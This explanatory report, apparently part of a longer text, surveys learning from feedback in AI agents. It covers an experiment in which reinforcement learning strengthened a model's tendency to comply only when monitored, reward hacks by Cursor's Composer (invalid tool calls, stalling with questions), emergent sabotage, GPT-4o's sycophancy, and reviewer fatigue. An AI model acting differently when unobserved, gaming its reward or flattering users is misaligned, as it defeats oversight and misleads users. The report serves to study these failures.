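The researchers then put the model in three environments, each with a company policy that made it serve some users worse. In the first, a sales agent had to push the expensive plan on customers who needed only the free one. In the second, a coding agent had to skip an error check for users on the free tier. In the third, an assistant had to pass questions about biology and cybersecurity to a weaker model. The agent could look up whether anyone was monitoring the session, and the policy included a warning that a violation found in review could lead to the system being taken out of service.

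Reinforcement learning used only monitored sessions and rewarded compliance and good work. The researchers ran it four times in each environment. They took their results from the point where monitored compliance stopped improving, which they chose without looking at unmonitored behavior. The table shows the gap between monitored and unmonitored compliance in percentage points. The control is the same base model, trained to use tools and read information about oversight, but without the implanted traits.

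| Environment | Model with traits, before | Model with traits, after | Control, before | Control, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 10 | 95 | 35 | 6 to 39 |
| Error check | 1 | 61 | 2 | No gap |
| Sensitive questions | 18 | 43 | 0 | No gap |

With the traits, the average gap grew from 1–18 points to 43–95 points. The model's written reasoning also changed. Among the monitored sessions that the researchers analysed, the share in which it complied because of the consequences of being observed rose from 2–26% before reinforcement learning to 92–100% afterwards. Another language model made these classifications, and nobody has yet checked them against human judgements.

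The gap measures how much the model's behaviour depended on monitoring, not how much harm it did. For example, the sales agent recommended the plan that suited the customer when nobody was watching. The same dependence would be harmful if the policy protected customers, such as a rule about confirming bank accounts.

After the same reinforcement learning, the control showed no such behaviour in two of the three environments. In sales, its gap averaged 22 points across the four runs, down from 35 at the start, and its reasoning before training was mostly about following the policy. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues conclude that the implanted traits, and not reinforcement learning alone, caused the effect. But in the error-check environment, the control rarely looked up whether anyone was monitoring it, so it could hardly have behaved differently when someone was. It had also received far less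 training before reinforcement learning began, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the documents' content from that of the extra training.

The attempts to replicate the result with other models, all in the sales environment, were mixed:

- With Qwen3.8-27B, three of the four runs reached gaps of 96 to 100 points. The fourth had a gap of 13 points when the stopping rule ended it, and 87 later. The researchers examined the reasoning in two of the runs, and in one of them the model mostly complied because the policy told it to.
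- With Qwen3.5-397B, the gap was 31 points before reinforcement learning and 25 after, so training preserved it without amplifying it.
- With the Nemotron models, the replication failed. Two of them rarely looked up the monitoring status and showed almost no gap before reinforcement learning. The largest, Nemotron-Ultra, showed only a small gap afterwards.

The gap could also shrink with more training. In the environment with sensitive questions, it had fallen in all four runs by the eighteenth training step, and to 6 points or less in three of them, because the model had begun to comply when unmonitored too. In the sales environment, it stayed above 80 points. A model trained in one environment also behaved this way in the other two, but the three environments were built alike. On an independent test in which an agent's task threatened its own continued operation, reinforcement learning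 didn't increase misconduct.

The researchers chose the traits because they expected them to produce this behaviour, and they worded the requests in each environment to make it more likely. The result therefore does not show how often ordinary training would produce such a model. It does show that rewarding monitored work can strengthen a model's existing tendency to comply only when watched, even though the reward never favours that tendency.

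Feedback can also miss a whole type of task. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic described such a case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and trained it in some of Anthropic's real coding environments. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code. Safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

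This is weaker evidence about monitoring, because the safety training differed from the agent's work in format, not in whether anyone was watching. The practical problem is similar, though, since correcting the model in one setting didn't correct it in another. A shop that rates only its agent's messages to customers should likewise not assume that the lessons extend to the agent's payments. Safety training on a wider range of situations did work, as did preventing the cheating. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there also stopped it from generalising to worse behaviour.

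### Supervisors who disagree or get tired

Reviewing every ticket would cover unmonitored work but give supervisors far more to read. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) examined how consistently reviewers judge an agent's actions and what happens when they have too many to judge. The test set contained 125 actions by coding agents, such as installing a package or deleting a folder, many chosen because they were hard to classify. Three reviewers labelled each action as safe, in need of approval, or forbidden.

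Their agreement was κ = 0.52. This statistic corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P − P_chance) / (1 − P_chance)

Here P is the share of comparisons in which two reviewers chose the same label, and P_chance is the share expected if they had labelled at random in their usual proportions. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If the three labels were equally common, chance agreement would be 33%, and a κ of 0.52 would mean two reviewers agreed on about 68% of the actions.

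The reviewers were three language-model personas that Turan had set up as cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance. The cautious and strict reviewers agreed fairly well, with a κ of 0.71, but the pragmatic one reached only 0.42 and 0.47 with the other two. It called 87 actions safe, compared with 45 for the cautious reviewer. Personas with different attitudes to risk were likely to disagree, so 0.52 measures agreement among these personas on a deliberately hard set. Human supervisors might agree more if they share a scoring guide, or less if they don't.

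Disagreement of this kind would still matter for training, because the agent can't infer a consistent rule if one supervisor gives a goodwill refund 5 out of 5 and another gives it 2. It may learn a compromise that neither of them wants. If it can tell who will review a ticket, it could learn to suit each supervisor separately. The shop can measure the problem with little effort by having two people rate the same sample of tickets and calculating κ for each kind of decision. Where agreement is low, the shop should clarify the policy before training on the ratings.

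Turan's second result concerns fatigue, and comes entirely from a simulation. The model assumes that a reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C actions and then gets worse:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where n is the number of actions the reviewer has received so far. With C at 25, reliability falls to 60% by the forty-fifth action and reaches its minimum of 20% at the sixty-fifth. A separate program scores each action for risk and decides whether to send it to the reviewer or let it through.

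| Actions before fatigue sets in (C) | Best share to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this simulation, reviewing everything is always worse than reviewing about two thirds, because reviewing safe actions uses up attention needed for the dangerous ones. Turan acknowledges that this follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which no one fitted to real reviewers. The curve also doesn't account for rest breaks. A shop that spread its tickets over more people or several days might be able to review everything without the loss.

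*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which long use of automated systems weakened people's critical thinking and vigilance. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. In one cited study, experienced developers often treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Some of this evidence comes from older kinds of automation or from chatbots, so it may not transfer exactly to someone who supervises an agent.

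Mitchell and colleagues then argue that poor oversight can reinforce itself, because developers use people's responses to train the next version of a model. They present this as a possibility and didn't measure it. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 of every 100 tickets contain a harmful mistake and the shop trains its agent on the tickets that supervisors approve. If supervisors catch nine of the ten mistakes and approve everything else, about 1% of the training examples are bad. If fatigue cuts this to five out of ten, the share rises to about 5%. A rise of this size could matter, because Khalifa and colleagues' model learned to cheat when only about 1.2% of its training examples involved cheating.

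Fatigue also makes penalties less effective, because an error that tired supervisors seldom catch can gain the agent more reward than it loses in penalties. The agent would then make more errors, giving the supervisors more to catch.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend training supervisors to recognise fatigue, rotating them, and designing interfaces that make people stop and think at important decisions. The shop could also store how many tickets a supervisor had read when giving each rating, and leave ratings from the end of long sessions out of training until someone has checked a sample. It is still unknown whether this would produce a better agent. To find out, researchers would have to train one agent on ratings from rested supervisors and another on ratings from tired ones, and compare the two on tickets whose correct outcome they had established separately.

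## Learning from live feedback in deployed systems

Only a few companies have disclosed that they train a deployed AI system on its users' reactions. Cursor updates its coding models several times a day based on how programmers respond to them, and Lyft introduced a similar method in 2021 for matching drivers with riders. OpenAI and Meta have turned people's reactions to chatbot replies into rewards for training. ESCROW, the system that maintains a bank's document-auditing agent, also learns from corrections made during use, but it doesn't change the model's weights. Nearly all the published figures come from the companies themselves, and Cursor's figures don't include sample sizes or starting values.

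### When to show a suggestion

Cursor's simplest case is Tab. Whenever a programmer types or moves the cursor, this model predicts the next change to the code and may show it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

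0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does better to show the suggestion when p is above 25% and to show nothing when it is below.

Taken literally, this reward would favour trivial suggestions. A closing bracket that programmers accept 95% of the time would average 0.70, while a ten-line function accepted half the time would average only 0.25. Cursor's actual reward also depends on a suggestion's size and on whether the model can go on to suggest changes elsewhere in the code.

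The training method needs responses to the current version of the model. Once Cursor changes the weights, earlier responses reflect the previous version's choices, much as a supervisor's rating from March may mislead an agent in June. Cursor therefore releases a new version and collects the data for the next update within 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together, these figures suggest that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the gain was mostly fewer interruptions. For example, if programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70. Acceptance reflects only the programmer's first reaction, and a suggestion that looks right can still contain a bug.

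### Updating Composer every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains it on live use. Software in the editor records how people respond to the current version. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions, converts them into rewards and updates the model's weights. Before releasing the new version, it checks for significant regressions with a set of tests that includes its own benchmark, CursorBench. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

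The company also trains Composer in simulated coding environments, but a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Live training avoids the need to guess how users would react, a need that is a weakness of the studies described earlier that used language models as stand-ins for users.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, in which different users receive different versions. With the improved version, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. These results come from real work, which is true of few experiments in this field. But Cursor did not publish the length of the test or any margin of error. Some users may also have complained less because the agent was faster.

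Only a company with a great many users can detect effects this small. Suppose 10% of sessions originally included a dissatisfied message, and the true rate fell by 3.13% of that, to about 9.7%. A test would need roughly 142,000 sessions with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. A shop that handled 500 tickets a day would need more than a year and a half to collect them. Jackson and colleagues note that the training signal is noisy and that training needs large batches to make progress, even when all the data come from the current version of the model. A company that copied the five-hour cycle without that much traffic would be training mostly on noise.

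### Two reward hacks

Composer learned two ways to avoid bad ratings. The first was to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which worked because Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained one.

Discarding examples with broken calls gave those calls an advantage. Suppose a valid attempt at a hard task succeeds one time in five, earning 1 for success and −1 for failure. Its average reward is −0.6, so training makes valid attempts less likely. A discarded broken call receives no penalty, so it becomes more likely as valid attempts become less likely. Here the agent's own action determined whether it counted, whereas in the experiments on monitored and unmonitored work the agent could only find out whether its actions would count. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and giving them a negative reward.

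The second hack was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking too many questions worse than editing. Without a fix, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the reward, though it hasn't published the new formula.

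Tab's reward has the same structure, since showing nothing earns zero, but its designers chose the threshold deliberately. A similar calculation could have set a threshold for Composer. If a kept edit earned 1, an undone edit −1 and a question 0, asking would earn more on average than editing whenever the edit had less than a 50% chance of being kept. A penalty of 0.4 for each question would lower that threshold to 30%.

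The published measures could have looked good while this was happening. Suppose that of 100 requests, 70 are easy and the agent's edits survive 90% of the time, while 30 are risky and its edits survive 40% of the time. If the agent attempts them all, 75 edits survive out of 100. If it attempts only the easy ones and asks questions about the rest, 63 survive out of 70. The survival rate rises from 75% to 90%, but users get 12 fewer useful edits. The shop would likewise have to track both how many cases its agent resolves and how well it resolves them.

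### Do real users make hacking harder?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because every step from data collection to reward calculation can contain an exploitable gap, but also makes hacks harder to hide. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark exposes it. They say real users, who want their code to work, can expose a hack and so reveal the flaw that allowed it.

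This is partly right. A live system produces evidence that a simulation doesn't, such as complaints, abandoned sessions and the falling edit rate that revealed the second hack. But users' reactions did not correct either hack by themselves. Engineers had to change how the system calculated the reward, and until they did, more training would have strengthened the behaviour. Jackson and colleagues also say that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is true, but in a reward hack the reward does not capture what users want.

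The argument is also weaker for harms that users don't notice. A programmer may keep an edit containing a security flaw for months, and it would count as a success on both of Cursor's user measures. The short cycle can deliver a repair within hours, but it can also spread a new hack just as fast. Most users now respond within an hour of an edit, but Cursor expects agents to work unattended for longer, which will make feedback rarer but let users judge a complete result. Cursor has already added written hints for specific mistakes in Composer 2.5.

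### When approval becomes the reward

OpenAI had a more public failure with user feedback. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's account of how this happened.

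The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is useful, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer.

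An invented example shows how a small change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply 3 points above the candid one. If the thumbs reward has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the candid reply leads by

(1 − w) − 3w = 1 − 4w

When the thumbs reward has a weight of 10%, the candid reply scores 0.6 higher than the flattering one. Above 25%, the flattering reply scores higher, so the thumbs reward can change which reply training favours without dominating the total.

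OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs reward, so the case doesn't show how much of the damage that reward caused. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), which reproduces part of OpenAI's first explanation, blames too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Its A/B tests, which rely on measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, suggested that users liked the new model. Because training had rewarded approval and these tests also measured approval, they could hardly have revealed a model that was too eager to please. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive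 signals from users. It later described that decision as wrong.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics are good.

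*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) gives a smaller example of what a model can learn from users' approval. Meta trained a reward model on a million conversations with Meta AI, 100,000 of which included a "love" reaction from the user. People tended to give this reaction to encouraging messages, factual answers they believed were correct, and messages that ended a conversation on a good note. The reward model learned to score warm, emotional language highly, often in farewells. It was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and Meta's researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

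The farewells illustrate a credit assignment problem. A user who reacts to a goodbye may be pleased with the help that came before it, but the reaction is linked to the last message. If the shop rewarded its agent for being thanked, the agent could learn to wish customers a wonderful day and close the ticket, whether or not it had solved the problem. The shop could instead link the customer's reaction to the whole case and check separately whether the refund was correct.

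### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's driverless cars are also planners, though not language-model agents. Their record with school buses shows how hard it can be to tell whether a correction has worked. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights while picking up or dropping off children. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

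*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, gives the company's explanation. The software already included features to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, it could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on to get out of the way. The existing features had not caused this problem before, so it was a regression caused by an update to a different part of the system.

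Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed software that no longer prioritized moving out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with flashing lights. The recall followed on 10 December and covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. Waymo knew of no collisions and linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all from before 15 November.

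The Austin school district had filmed more violations than that. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reported 19 between 19 August and 14 November. That period began a day before the faulty release, and the first event that Waymo traced to the fault came on 22 September. Some of the violations therefore seem to have had other causes, which fixing this fault might not remove.

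Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported that the district had complained of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. At least some of these may have involved cars still waiting for the update. That doesn't explain the incident on 1 December, when the district filmed a Waymo car passing a bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*.

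On 12 January 2026, a remote worker's mistake led an automated car to pass a school bus that was loading students. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, describes the sequence in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then asked a remote worker in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. An uncertain agent is supposed to stop and ask, as the car did, but in this case the answer made it less safe.

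By March 2026 the district had issued Waymo 25 tickets since August, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, said that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is a little unfair because it sets individual drivers against a whole fleet, though cars that share software ought to be able to all learn at once from a single ticket. Waymo knew about the tickets, since it paid them all on time, and in December it collected data on the district's buses. It is not publicly known whether the tickets or the data were ever used to train the cars.

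Federal investigations are continuing. The NTSB opened its investigation in January and, as Talk1370 reported, added another incident, from 25 March, in which a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus. On 6 November, NHTSA replaced its original evaluation with a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query could lead to a further recall. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported NHTSA's finding that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete.

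NHTSA says most of the Waymo school bus incidents it counted came after the software fix, but the period after the fix was also much longer. If NHTSA counted incidents until it opened the query, its count covers about 13 school weeks before the fix was complete and roughly 35 after. At a constant weekly rate, 73% of the incidents would have come after the fix. If the true share was 60%, the weekly rate fell by more than 40%. The totals are confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which also quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March. A proper comparison would need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus before and after the fix. Waymo has said only that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week (Carrier Management, 2026).

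The record shows that violations continued after the update, but not why. Waymo described what the new software does but not how it made the change, which could have involved a rewritten rule, a retrained model or both. The case is therefore not evidence for or against reinforcement learning from live feedback, and nothing suggests that the cars learned to avoid being caught.

Operators also have to decide what to do while a correction is still unproven. The school district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools during pick-up and drop-off times, and Waymo refused. But when its cars had problems in construction zones in 2026, the company restricted freeway driving until it had a fix, according to a later recall report from NHTSA. A restriction like this works as an enforcement layer. It costs some business, but it doesn't depend on anyone having found the right cause.

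### Should deployed agents keep learning?

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, argue that companies are too quick to stop their agents from learning. Their argument applies to what they call measurable deployment, where an agent can't reach the best possible behaviour with the capacity, time and data it has, but still receives a reward signal after release. In this setting, they say, the best agent never stops learning, because any fixed behaviour could be improved and the agent can use the reward to find where.

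The paper gives four reasons why an agent that stops learning falls behind. Its own actions change its surroundings, as when a recommendation system alters what its users like. Those surroundings also change for other reasons, such as the seasons or wear on machinery. The people in charge change the goals, including safety rules. Situations also arise that training never covered. In a small demonstration, a fixed program for balancing a pendulum fails as the joint rusts, while one that keeps learning copes. Some agents can still stop learning, according to the paper, such as a program that has solved the game of checkers.

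Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders learns from live feedback by updating its value estimates from the outcomes of real matches. Each match moves a driver across the city, which changes the matches that are possible next. Lyft tested the system by switching the whole market back and forth between the old and new methods, because two halves of a divided market would have competed for the same drivers. It reported millions of additional rides and more than $30 million in additional revenue a year. The reward is harder to inflate than a thumbs-up because a completed ride is close to what both the company and the passenger want.

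Neither Lyft's results nor Cursor's fully support the paper's conclusion. Both companies compared a new system with an older one. To show that constant updates were responsible for the results, they would have to compare the constantly updated system with the same system retrained, say, once a month. Cursor's engineers, not its models, also set the update schedule, and a new version of Composer has to pass tests before anyone uses it.

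Behdin and colleagues consider the objection that companies already retrain their models when performance drops. They reply that this leaves the timing and direction of learning to human judgement, whereas an agent could find a better moment itself. For an agent that handles other people's money, human control over the timing looks more like a benefit. OpenAI could undo its update because it still had the previous version and knew which one it was. Behdin and colleagues advise treating saved models as "evolving rather than versioned artifacts", which would make such a recovery harder, although they also recommend keeping a fallback ready.

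Another objection is that good initial training, or learning from the text in the context, may be enough. Behdin and colleagues regard broad initial training as a useful start that can't anticipate everything, and consider it an open question whether a limited context can support this kind of learning. But ESCROW and PolicyBank improved agents considerably through stored text alone, so language-model agents can improve without changes to their weights.

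The paper's largest concession is about the quality of the reward, which may be rare, late, missing or corrupted by a worn sensor. It therefore limits its claim to cases where a signal exists and "can be trusted". Its examples of reliable feedback include click-through rates, revenue and the acceptance of suggestions. These are reliable in the sense that a company can record them accurately, but so are thumbs ratings, and OpenAI's records of those were presumably accurate while the model was getting worse. An agent that can change what its users like may also raise its reward by doing so, which makes the first of the four reasons for continual learning a danger as well.

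The last objection is about safety. Developers can test a frozen agent at length before release, but they have much less time to test one that changes every few hours. Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen agent also becomes unsafe as the world changes, and that an agent that keeps learning could adapt to new regulations without full retraining. Their first point is sound, but such adaptation works poorly for prohibitions, because an agent that learns only from rewards has to exceed a new refund limit before it can discover that the limit exists.

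The paper suggests that a company ask whether its system still receives feedback after release, whether performance declines if nobody intervenes, and whether periodic retraining is too costly, too slow or insufficient. The shop's system does still receive feedback, and its performance would probably decline because the shop's rules change. But the shop can handle most of those changes with text and software, and it has too few tickets to learn much from a day's ratings. Occasional retraining on checked cases would suit it better than continuous updates from live feedback.

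### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets a rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. The high-risk category includes software for screening job applicants. Developers of these learning systems must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. Article 15 also requires all high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime.

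Suppose a recruitment agent wrongly gives low rankings to applicants who have had a career break, and recruiters interview and rate only the people it ranks highly. If the company then trains the agent on those ratings, they will include no evidence that the rejected applicants were good, and the bias can persist or grow. The company could counter this by interviewing a random sample of low-ranked applicants and including the results in training.

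The rule does not cover most of the systems described above. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies agents by what they do. It lists transparency duties for ordinary customer-service and coding agents, and treats a customer-service agent as high-risk if it contributes to decisions about credit or insurance. The shop's refund agent and Composer would therefore normally fall outside Article 15. A driver-matching system could come closer to being covered, because the high-risk list includes software that allocates work based on people's behaviour or personal traits.

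These questions can arise even if an agent's weights don't change. The Act's definition of an AI system mentions adaptiveness after deployment, and Nannini and colleagues take this to include accumulated memory and adjustments based on feedback. An EU bank that used skills revised by feedback to assess people's creditworthiness would also have reason to consider the rule.

Continued learning can also trigger a new assessment. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later change that affects compliance counts as a substantial modification, and the system must be assessed again, unless the provider defined and documented the change in the original assessment. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. A provider that wants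 its agent to keep learning would need to set limits on what may change and keep records that show whether the agent has stayed within them.

The starting date depends on whether a proposed amendment became law. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2027 for high-risk systems built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. This was still a proposal when Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026. If the delay became law before August 2026, the duty for recruitment and credit systems starts by December 2027. Otherwise it already applies, so a provider needs to check the current text of the Act before relying on the later date.
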